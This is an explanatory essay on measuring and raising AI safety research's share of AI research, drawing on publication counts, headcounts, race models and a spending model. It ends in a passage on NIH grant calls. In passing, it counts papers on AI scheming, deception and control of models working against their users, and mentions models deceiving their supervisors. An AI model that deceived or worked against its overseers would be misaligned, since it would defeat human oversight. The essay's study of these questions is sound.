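# How to increase AI safety research as a share of AI research

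## What counts as AI safety research, and how large is its share?

Artificial intelligence (AI) research studies and builds computer systems that perform tasks such as recognising images, writing text and code, or steering machines. Universities, companies and public institutes together publish roughly 300,000 AI research articles a year in English. Most of this research aims to make AI systems more capable, cheaper, or useful in a particular industry. A small part, AI safety research, aims to prevent or reduce harm from these systems, such as a chatbot helping someone build a weapon, a credit-scoring program rejecting applicants because of their race, or a future system pursuing goals its makers never wanted. Many researchers, funders and officials think this part is too small. Recent estimates of its share range from about 2% to more than 8%, depending on who does the counting and what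 they count.

*AI safety research* means research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems. *Capabilities research* means research aimed at making AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Some AI research, such as a proof about learning theory or a program for sorting X-rays, may be neither. The *safety share* is safety research as a fraction of all AI research, measured in papers, people, money or *compute*, the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI models. Headcounts use the *full-time equivalent* (FTE), one person's full working time, so two researchers who each spend half their week on safety count as one FTE. The *counterfactual effect* of a programme is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. If a foundation pays for fifty safety papers and the same researchers would have written forty of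 them anyway, its counterfactual effect is ten papers.

### Where the boundary runs

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a definition close to the one above. They hold that a project counts as AI safety research exactly when it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. They think most safety researchers would agree if asked, but that many don't follow this definition in practice, often reserving the label for work on catastrophic risks from future systems. They favor the wide definition partly because disciplinary boundaries influence who collaborates with whom, whom officials consult as experts, and how a field sets its priorities.

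People who count AI safety papers define the field differently. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), deliberately defines it broadly, as research on making AI systems do their intended job in real-world conditions with few bad side effects. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, use a narrow definition that covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They took this definition from the safety policies of the companies that build the most capable models, and they chose it in order to criticise it, because they think it leaves out racial harm.

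AI safety's measured share of research depends substantially on whether fairness counts as safety. A typical fairness paper might test whether a hiring program scores equally qualified men and women alike. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count that as safety, and ETO's rules include undesired bias (though not abstract arguments about what fairness is). Silva and Oduro put fairness in a separate ethics class, unless the paper treats bias mainly as a safety problem of the most capable models. Their corpus has 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, of which they class 2,182 (3.1%) as safety. Counting their 1,778 papers on fairness and discrimination as safety too would raise the share to 5.7%, and counting the whole ethics class, which also includes privacy, copyright and governance, would raise it to 9.2%.

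Adversarial robustness is harder to classify. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model fails on it. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign can make an image classifier mistake it for a speed limit sign. For some years this subject dominated the technical literature that people called safety. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) grouped papers by their citation links and found eight safety-related clusters with 15,197 papers in total. One cluster, almost entirely about adversarial examples, held 4,406 of them. ETO counts all such work as safety research. Silva and Oduro divide it by the type of model, counting attacks on narrow image classifiers as reliability research and attacks on language models as safety research.

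That rule and a few like it greatly change the count. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, had already sorted papers from overlapping conferences, using a broader definition of safety that includes robustness and uncertainty. Silva and Oduro matched 1,882 of that study's safety papers to their own corpus. They classified only 27% of these as safety, 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning, where some papers use "safety" in a different sense. For ethics papers, the agreement was 81%. So researchers agree much more on what counts as AI ethics than on what counts as AI safety.

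A paper on training models to follow instructions could reasonably count as either safety or capabilities research. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the ones people prefer. This can make a model refuse dangerous requests, but it also turns a raw text predictor into something customers will pay for. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list the method among research that prevents harm. ETO includes alignment with human intentions, but its rules of thumb lean against including papers that argue mainly from better benchmark scores. Silva and Oduro class 398 papers, 18% of their safety total, as alignment training. Without those papers, their safety share falls from 3.1% to 2.6%.

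### Counting papers

ETO's count has the widest coverage. CSET staff labelled articles by hand as safety or not safety, revising the definition as they went. ETO then wrote simple rules, many of them based on keywords, and kept the rules that had a precision of at least 74% on test articles. It used these rules to roughly label a much larger set of articles, trained a statistical classifier on those labels, and ran the classifier over every English-language AI article in its collection. ETO warns readers to treat the results as estimates.

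ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* (2025) reported about 45,000 AI safety articles for 2018–2023. Yearly output grew by 312% over that period, but safety still made up only about 2% of AI research. ETO's earlier report, *The state of global AI safety research* (2024), gave about 30,000 articles for 2017–2022, with growth of 315% and the same 2% share.

Safety's share of AI research rose even though both reported figures are 2%. Each figure is an average over six years, and the two periods have five years in common, so the averages hide changes from year to year. ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports about 1.2 million AI articles for 2017–2022, with yearly output more than doubling. If safety articles quadrupled while all AI articles somewhat more than doubled, the yearly share must have risen, perhaps by three quarters. Rounding also hides a little of the rise, since 30,000 safety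 articles out of 1.2 million is 2.5%.

ETO's data now cover 2019–2024. The new country table in ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. ETO's matching table for all of AI implies about 1.84 million articles. Safety's share is therefore about 3% worldwide, about 4.5% for the United States and about 1.5% for China. Some of the rise from 2% to 3% may not be real growth, since ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions changes to the underlying collection. The Chinese figure is especially uncertain. ETO's *Documentation* explains that the data leave out articles without an English title or abstract, which excludes much Chinese work.

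Counts of conference papers give a different result. Machine-learning researchers publish much of their best-regarded work at a few yearly conferences, including the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). A 2026 count used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted by these three from 2019 onwards as safety, reliability, ethics or general capabilities, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classified 2,328 papers (4.2%) as safety.

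| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All other papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,692 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,643 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,643 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,950 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,518 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,535 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 11,505 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 10,980 |

Silva and Oduro's ten conferences show nearly the same curve: 34 safety papers (0.5%) in 2020, 160 (1.5%) in 2023, 580 (4.0%) in 2024 and 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. Their first pass kept the 3,172 papers that might be about safety, and their second removed those that treated safety as a side note. To check the labels, they ran a model from another developer on a sample. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper 98% of the time. They agreed on whether safety was more than a side note 85% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. This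 uncertainty affects the level of the share more than its direction, because the unfiltered series rises in step with the filtered one.

The two conference counts are not fully independent, because both used models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and sorted papers into almost identical classes. Roytburg and Miller instead filtered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences using 216 hand-picked keywords and then a language model. They found 2,874 papers purely about safety, or 2.8%, and 609 that mixed safety with ethics. Their 2.8% is close to Silva and Oduro's 3.1% for the same six years, but this is partly luck. Roytburg and Miller used a wider definition and lacked the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, and the two teams mostly disagree about which papers count as safety research.

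ETO's 2% and the three-conference count's 8% differ mostly because they cover different years. ETO's figure covers 2018–2023. Over 2019–2023, the three conferences accepted 22,661 papers, of which 215, or just under 1%, were safety papers. Silva and Oduro's figures for 2020–2023 also give 0.9%. For roughly the same years, then, the conferences show a smaller share of safety research than ETO does, as one would expect from a narrower definition. The conference share nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, then doubled again by 2026.

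Safety's share also depends on which papers are in the denominator. ETO's 2% is a share of all AI research, including nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, most of which would never go to a machine-learning conference. A smaller denominator makes the share larger. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covered only generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and the like, and 438 of the 3,140 papers in its academic sample, or 14%, dealt with safety and reliability. Because the denominators differ, the gap between 2% and 14% doesn't show that safety research has grown sevenfold.

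All these counts are incomplete. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, point out that no peer-reviewed conference is devoted to AI safety alone, and that the newest safety work often appears in preprints and on blogs. The conference counts exclude both. No count of publications can include research that companies don't publish.

A rising share also shows little about which safety problems get attention. In the three-conference count, interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) leads with 657 of the 2,328 papers, followed by alignment training with 457, adversarial robustness with 298 and red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, with 286. Scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that know more than their supervisors, has 164. Scheming and deception by models have 34. Control, which looks for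 ways to use a model safely even if it is working against its users, has nine, and biological risk has three. Silva and Oduro found the same imbalance. In their corpus, control, deception, dangerous-capability tests and biological risk together came to 28 of 2,182 papers, so the dangers that feature most in public arguments for AI safety make up about 1% of the peer-reviewed safety work they counted. Some research on these dangers surely exists outside the conferences.

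### Counting people

The usual estimate of how many people work on AI safety comes from one person's spreadsheet. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) listed 67 active organisations doing technical safety research, with about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs), and 49 doing non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy, with about 500. The 2022 estimates were 300 and 100 FTEs. For each organisation, McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made an intuitive guess.

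The technical number is probably too low, most likely because it misses people inside companies. The list counts 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. It includes only teams that work on safety full time, and McAleese acknowledges that large numbers of other staff may work on it some of the time. One commenter put Google DeepMind's safety team alone at more than 40. Another noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years rise with each revision, and inferred that the current figure should be 50–100% higher, which would put the true number between 900 and 1,200.

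McAleese's estimate also undercounts university researchers. It covers organisations that came up in the search and that focus on safety or contribute significantly to it, and only about fifteen of these are university groups. A professor who spends a third of her time on safety belongs in a full-time-equivalent count, but she isn't in this one. By comparison, Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 people whose papers in their dataset were purely about safety, 1,233 of them with two papers or more. These are authors rather than full-time equivalents, though, and most wrote only one such paper in six years, under a generous definition of safety. In the three-conference data, only about one in six of the 2026 safety papers has a traceable link to a known safety organisation or funder, which also suggests that a count based on known organisations misses many researchers.

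The non-technical number, by contrast, is too high as a count of researchers, because it includes 50 FTEs at the European AI Office, which is a regulator, and 20 at the campaign group Pause AI.

### How fast the share can rise

Safety research can grow quickly and still shrink as a share of AI research. According to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), five leading AI conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, which is growth of about 26% a year. Safety papers at those conferences therefore had to increase about tenfold over the decade to keep the same share.

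The arithmetic is short. Let S be the yearly amount of safety research and C the yearly amount of all other AI research. If S grows at a continuous rate *a* and C at a continuous rate *b*, then after *t* years

S/C = (S₀/C₀) × e^((a − b)t)

where S₀ and C₀ are the starting amounts. The difference *a* − *b* is the *growth gap*. The share rises only when the gap is positive, and how fast it rises depends on the gap and the starting point, not on either growth rate alone. A share *s* corresponds to a ratio S/C of s/(1 − s), so a share of 2% means a ratio of 0.0204 and a share of one third means a ratio of 0.5. Getting from one to the other multiplies S/C by 24.5. The natural logarithm of 24.5 is 3.2, and dividing 3.2 by the gap gives the number of years: 32 at a gap of 0.10 a year, 6.4 at a gap of 0.50.

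At the three conferences, safety papers grew from 9 to 999 in seven years, a continuous rate of 0.67 a year, while other papers grew from 2,692 to 10,980, a rate of 0.20. The observed gap between these rates is therefore 0.47 (the rounded percentages in the table give 0.49). This estimate is sensitive to the small number of safety papers in 2019. If the language model had found 18 that year instead of nine, the gap would be 0.37. Growth was also uneven. Nearly a third of the rise in S/C, on a logarithmic scale, happened between 2023 and 2024, when the gap for that single year was about 1.0. The gap has since fallen to 0.40 and then 0.34.

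The gaps are much smaller in ETO's broader data. For 2017–2022 the gap was at most 0.15 a year. For 2019–2024 it works out to about 0.04 a year in the United States, where safety articles grew by 66% and AI research as a whole by 35%, and about 0.15 a year in China, where safety articles grew by 365% and AI research as a whole by 119%.

| Growth gap per year | Where it comes from | Years from 2% to one third | Years from 8.3% to one third |
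|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | ETO, United States, 2019–2024 | 80 | 43 |
| 0.10 | Illustration | 32 | 17 |
| 0.15 | ETO, world, 2017–2022 (upper limit); China, 2019–2024 | 21 | 11 |
| 0.34 | Three conferences, 2025–2026 | 9.4 | 5.0 |
| 0.50 | Illustration | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| 0.53 | Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 | 6.0 | 3.2 |

Each row assumes that a gap stays constant while the share rises. The conference figures already suggest that it doesn't, so none of the rows should be read as a forecast.

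The definition affects the measured growth in safety's share as much as it affects the level. Silva and Oduro's ethics class stayed at roughly 5–7% of accepted papers. Counting it as safety, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition largely would, gives a combined share of 5.1% in 2020 and 12.4% in 2025. This is higher than the share for safety alone in both years, but the growth gap drops from 0.53 to 0.19. The fast growth is in a fairly specific body of work, much of it on large language models, while older subjects such as fairness have grown roughly as fast as the rest of AI. This may be one reason why ETO, which uses a broad definition, finds so much less change.

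The trend looks worse when measured by headcount. McAleese's fitted curve shows technical safety FTEs growing at 21% a year. The only figure for capabilities researchers is a rough one from a commenter on the analysis, who read growth of 30–40% a year off another chart. Taken at face value, the two rates give a negative gap, between −0.07 and −0.15, and the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers (S/C) would halve every five to ten years. I would not rely on this estimate, and McAleese gives a reason not to.

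The curve uses each organisation's present staff count for every year since it opened, so Google DeepMind counts for 30 FTEs as early as 2010. This overstates the early totals and understates growth. McAleese's own totals, 300 technical FTEs in 2022 and 600 in 2025, imply growth of about 26% a year, though they come from different lists.

Even a corrected headcount might lag behind the paper counts, because McAleese counts only people whose job is safety. The conference data also include other people who write safety papers, and most of the recent growth has come from them. Research on other topics has grown too. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of safety papers at Silva and Oduro's ten conferences rose by 702, while the number of other papers rose by 4,945.

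## Why raise the share, and when would that fail to make AI safer?

Raising safety's share of AI research makes sense only if companies and governments now pay for too little safety research. The main reason to think they do is that knowledge about how to make AI safe is close to a *public good*, something people benefit from whether or not they helped pay for it. Markets usually supply too little of such goods. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Bostrom (2002) argued that reducing dangers that could end human civilisation is a global public good, and he wanted an international framework to share the cost.

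Suppose a company could spend $200 million on a method that would prevent $10 billion of expected harm worldwide. If the company would bear only 1% of that harm, the method is worth $100 million to it, so the company would lose money by paying for the method, even though the world would gain far more than the method cost. A rival could also read the published paper and use the method for free.

This argument is weaker for some safety work. Customers want chatbots that follow instructions and don't insult them, so companies have their own reasons to fund that research. The shortfall should be worst for research that mostly benefits outsiders or addresses dangers from models that nobody sells yet. The three-conference count loosely fits this, with far more papers on alignment training than on control.

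### What a race does to precautions

Companies would underfund a public good even if they didn't compete. Competition makes this worse, because a company that moves people and compute to safety has less of both for building its next model, and a rival may finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) works out the consequences in a mathematical model simple enough to solve by hand.

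In their model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a level of precautions *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where the "enmity" *e* ranges from 0, if the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

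Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all of them choose the same *s*. If one team cuts its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. Against this, it runs an extra risk ε in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, which costs ε/*n*. The teams go on cutting until the gain equals the cost, at

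s = μ/(en)

and the probability of disaster is then 1 − μ/(*en*). (If μ is at least *en*, they take full precautions.)

With two teams and both μ and *e* equal to 1, each team takes half the possible precautions and the probability of disaster is 50%. Because both have cut precautions equally, each still has a 50% chance of winning the race, but the risk of disaster lowers its expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.25. Both teams would prefer that everyone take full precautions, but a team that did so alone would lose the race.

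Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases where teams know their own capability or everybody's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ is 1:

| Enmity | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them increase the risk here. So does giving teams more information about their own and their rivals' capabilities, since a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to neglect safety.

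The model has one finish line, lets each team choose its precautions only once, and covers precautions in general, of which research is only a part. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closer to the question of research shares. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or beats people at a wide range of mental work. When more firms split the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects to be worse off by reaching AGI. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

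In that model, giving each AI company more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few companies, this can also lower the risk, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety, but above the critical number of companies it raises the risk. Even a donation earmarked for safety research could end up as general funding, because the company can cut its own safety budget by the same amount.

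Some evidence suggests that people behave as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. Company leaders describe a similar pressure. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount a discussion at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

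*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the usual comparison of the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that people overestimate the prize and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, companies and governments underinvest in safety partly because they misjudge their own interests, and good arguments could change their minds. But someone will have to change the incentives if the race models are right, because arguments alone won't be enough.

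### Getting safety there first

The arguments so far support more safety research, but not necessarily a larger share of AI research. The share matters if safety research has to produce results before a particular capability arrives.

Suppose a dangerous capability is 100 units of research away and the safeguard against it is 20 units away. Each year the world does 10 units of capabilities research and one unit of safety research, so the capability arrives after 10 years and the safeguard after 20. If both kinds of research double, they arrive after five and 10 years, and the world is still exposed for five years. If only safety research doubles, both arrive in year 10. For future dangers, then, the relative pace of the two kinds of research determines which arrives first. For harms that are already happening, the amount of safety research matters instead, because people need the safeguard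 as soon as possible, however fast capabilities research moves.

Bostrom named this strategy *differential technological development*. It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. He thought it nearly impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential. A ban would have to prevent every violation, and for some technologies a single violation could be fatal. But governments and funders can affect how fast different technologies develop, and sometimes their order of arrival. In biotechnology, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors to come before new biological weapons. He considered work that advances attack and defence equally to be neutral, unless a responsible country did it.

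Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, start from the example of climate change, where low-emission technologies reduce emissions without requiring people to give up electricity. They suggest advancing defences against a dangerous technology, safety features for it, and substitutes that make it unnecessary. To do this, a funder needs to foresee what a technology will do and be able to change its timing, and they think both are sometimes possible. They published the work in 2024 as *Risk-sensitive innovation*, still as a proposal for research funders, regulators and companies to consider. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, traces the basic idea to the followers of Mo Zi in ancient China, who spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make attacking a city impractical.

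The weak point of this argument is that it requires foresight about which technologies should come first. In the same 2002 paper, Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, despite its dangers, because it could help reduce other risks, such as those from nanotechnology. Many people who now want a larger safety share would put it among the technologies to delay.

Even with perfect foresight, raising the share may not leave enough time. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the race takes 18 months and ends in catastrophe 75% of the time. Gan took both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Requiring every company to use 25% of its compute for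 safety, instead of 5%, lowers the probability of catastrophe to 53.6%. A shared limit on capabilities research extends the race to 69 months and lowers the probability to 4.1%.

The gap arises because Gan assumes that half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Five times the share therefore makes learning only 1.6 times as fast, while slowing down gives researchers nearly four times as long to learn. If safety compute had better returns, a larger share would do more. These probabilities are not forecasts, but the same issue matters in practice, because a higher share will do less than hoped if safety research is limited more by time than by resources.

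### How much would be worth spending

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) treats this spending as ordinary insurance. American agencies value a typical life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year of GDP per head. Jones also compares AI with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP.

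In Jones's model, people choose what fraction *s* of income to spend on reducing a one-time risk of extinction. (This *s* has nothing to do with the precautions in the race model.) At the best level of spending,

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

where δ is the probability of extinction, V is the value of remaining life measured in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With cautious values of 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for V, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so it would be worth spending nearly 2% of GDP.

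The full calculation gives larger numbers. Its baseline assumes a 1% risk that arrives after 10 years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the risk starts at 0.5%, the best annual spending falls to 8.3% of GDP. Jones's 1% is well below many AI researchers' estimates. In a survey of more than 2,500 researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording.

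Jones then ran the model 10 million times with random values for the uncertain quantities. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. But it was zero in a third of them, where the risk was small and money did little to reduce it. In the baseline, optimal spending also falls to zero if spending becomes only a fifth as effective.

None of this gives weight to future generations. Adding a future population as large as today's raises the baseline to 29.5%. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley similarly conclude that standard cost-benefit analysis implies governments should spend much more to prevent catastrophes in general, even without any special concern for the distant future.

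Jones's result is a strong argument for spending more, provided that the spending reduces the risk. But it concerns total spending rather than safety's share of AI research, and that total includes everything that reduces the risk, including regulation and security. One percent of American GDP is roughly $290 billion a year. A field with somewhat more than a thousand full-time workers could not quickly spend even a small part of that well, so for now, how much the first extra billion would reduce the risk matters more than the best long-run level of spending.

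### Safety work that makes AI more capable

Safety research can also speed up the development of the dangerous capabilities it is meant to protect against. This *capability spillover* is the usual complaint about reinforcement learning from human feedback. Defenders of the method see it as a way to aim a system at what its users want, however capable the system is. Critics reply that people prefer smarter answers, so the training makes models smarter, or at least far more useful to businesses.

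A safety project can make AI safer even if it also advances capabilities. In the earlier example, one unit of safety research brings the safeguard forward by a year. If the same project also contributes *k* units of capabilities research, the capability arrives *k*/10 years sooner. The project helps as long as *k* is below 10, because so much capabilities research is going on anyway that each extra unit barely changes the date. In general, *k* has to stay below the ratio of yearly capabilities research to yearly safety research, so the smaller the safety share, the more spillover a project can have and still help.

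Human feedback is a hard case because it may have added a few units of capabilities research and also attracted investment by making models easier to sell. If a safety method raised capabilities research from 10 units a year to 15, the capability in the example would arrive after 6.7 years instead of 10, which is a bad trade for a safeguard that comes one year sooner. Spillovers also complicate rules about computing power because they change how much is lost by fixing the split, as Gan (2026) found in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*.

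Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to replace this sort of argument with measurement, by checking whether the standard tests of AI safety measured anything apart from a model's capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and combined them into a single capability score for each model. They used the weighted combination on which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by this score and by their results on each safety test, and measured how well the two rankings agreed.

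A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising models | 88.8% |
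| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another model | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
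| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half the benchmarks, including both tests of human preference, largely tracked capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. But bigger models did worse on flattery and weapons knowledge, so ordinary progress in capability would not fix these problems.

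The study is weaker evidence about human-feedback training than about the tests, because it compares different models, and a correlation across models can't show how much capability the training added to any one of them. A property can also be important even if it correlates highly with capability. Truthfulness, for example, is worth having even if models become truthful by becoming more capable. But a high correlation does suggest that the problem may shrink without much help from safety researchers. The study also left out interpretability, which had no well-established benchmarks.

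These correlations describe models from 2024 and earlier, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, and could change. Ren and colleagues thought that some older robustness tests had measured something separate from general ability in earlier models, but stopped doing so as models improved. They also had reason to doubt that researchers would keep following good advice. Early researchers on robustness to corrupted images proposed scores that adjusted for general ability, but later researchers went back to scores that didn't. One bias benchmark included easy questions only as a comparison, but Google DeepMind still reported the results as a safety measure.

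A target for the safety share would add to the temptation to relabel other work as safety research. Ren and colleagues describe work that counts as safety because a well-known safety team did it, companies that present capability gains as responsibility, and researchers who reword grant applications to suit a funder. Similar relabelling happened in nanotechnology. Relabelling could easily inflate the three-conference count, which relied on titles and abstracts, the easiest parts of a paper to reword.

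### Growth, deployment and present harms

If the field grows as fast as the number of safety papers recently has, it could fill with inexperienced people with too few supervisors, and most of them could end up working on whatever topic is fashionable. Lower average quality would not matter much on its own. If half of 100 papers are useful and later a quarter of 400 are, the number of useful papers has still doubled, from 50 to 100. The extra papers do harm if they take up the time of people who would otherwise have written or recognised the good ones.

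Crowding seems to me the more serious worry, because the conference papers already include far more work on interpretability than on control or biological risk. Newcomers tend to go where there are already supervisors, datasets and reviewers who know the subject. A bigger field could in principle spread out, since the thousandth interpretability researcher has more reason to look elsewhere than the tenth did, but funders may have to pay people to work on less crowded topics.

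A different objection is that safety research mainly lets companies release dangerous systems sooner. Fudenberg and Koh's model can make this precise. In it, two firms keep developing their technology until the proportional gain in profit from the next step, g(*t*), is less than the added risk of losing everything, λ(*t*), where *t* is the technology level. If each firm can see immediately whether the other has stopped, neither goes beyond the level where g(*t*) = λ(*t*). If safety research lowers λ, the firms develop the technology further.

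Suppose profits rise in proportion to *t*, so that g(*t*) = 1/*t*, and the hazard is *kt*. The firms stop at *t* = 1/√*k*. The hazard accumulated by then is *kt*²/2, which is always one half, so the probability of disaster is 39% for every value of *k*. Better safety research, which lowers *k*, therefore leads to more advanced AI but no reduction in risk. If profits grow exponentially with *t*, halving *k* doubles the accumulated hazard. If profits level off, safety research does reduce the accumulated hazard.

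The best reply is that this objection assumes firms decide when to stop. If a regulator fixes how far they may go, halving the hazard halves the accumulated hazard. Some safety research also gives firms a reason to stop earlier, such as a test showing that a model is more dangerous than they believed. And more advanced AI at the same risk is worth something, though not to people who thought the original risk was too high. The objection is therefore strongest against research that makes products easier to release, in a market with no outside limits.

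Critics who care more about present harms, such as biased decisions, invasions of privacy and misinformation, may think the money is going to the wrong problems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, whose definition of AI safety already covers these harms, answer that funders should judge every project by the harm it would prevent. They also want researchers who study social harms to work more with those who study catastrophic harms. Some methods are useful for both kinds of research. For example, looking inside a model might reveal that it is deceiving its users or using race to make a decision.

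Their definition removes the conflict over the label, but somebody still has to divide the budget by comparing a fairer hiring program with a small reduction in the chance of catastrophe. The hiring program would be the better choice in a third of Jones's runs. The publication data are somewhat reassuring, because ethics kept a roughly steady share of Silva and Oduro's papers while safety grew. Safety therefore mostly displaced other AI research, at least in papers, though grant money may have moved differently.

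### What to measure instead of the share

A better target would be *lead time*, the number of years by which a working safeguard precedes the dangerous capability it protects against. Lead time is negative if the capability arrives first. It has to be estimated separately for each danger, because a ten-year lead on biased hiring does nothing about models that deceive their supervisors. Forecasts of both arrival dates are often poor, but a funder can still ask how far a project is likely to move each date. The funder would then be considering spillovers, which a count of safety papers leaves out.

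Funders also need to know whether a safeguard works for reasons other than a better model. The simplest check is to test the same model with and without it. Where that is impractical, the design of the score can help, as Ren and colleagues show with calibration, which means how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A common measure, the Brier score, is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = (calibration error)² + refinement term

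The Brier score includes a refinement term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so the score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models, compared with 20.1% for calibration error alone. Anyone who reports only calibration error can't accidentally claim credit for accuracy. Ren and colleagues prefer correcting the metric itself to making rules about its proper use, which people tend to forget once a benchmark becomes popular.

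The share is still easier to measure than any of these, and funders will probably keep using it. They could at least set separate targets for neglected problems, because under a single target for all safety papers, a rare paper on control counts as much as another one on interpretability.

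## Do grants and prizes draw scientists into a new subject?

Most of the people who could work on a neglected problem are already working on something else. Grants do draw scientists into new subjects, but usually only into ones close to their own, and the effect fades. The main obstacle is *switching costs*, the output, reputation and time that a researcher loses by taking up a new subject. Economists have studied these moves mostly in American biomedicine, because the National Institutes of Health (NIH) keeps records of who applied for which grant.

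### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

Most scientists who apply to NIH propose their own topics. NIH also issues *directed grant calls*, which invite applications on a topic it has chosen, such as childhood brain tumours or treatments for opioid abuse. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to make a scientist change topic. The data cover 453 calls from 2006 to 2009, most of which offered a total of $2–3 million each.

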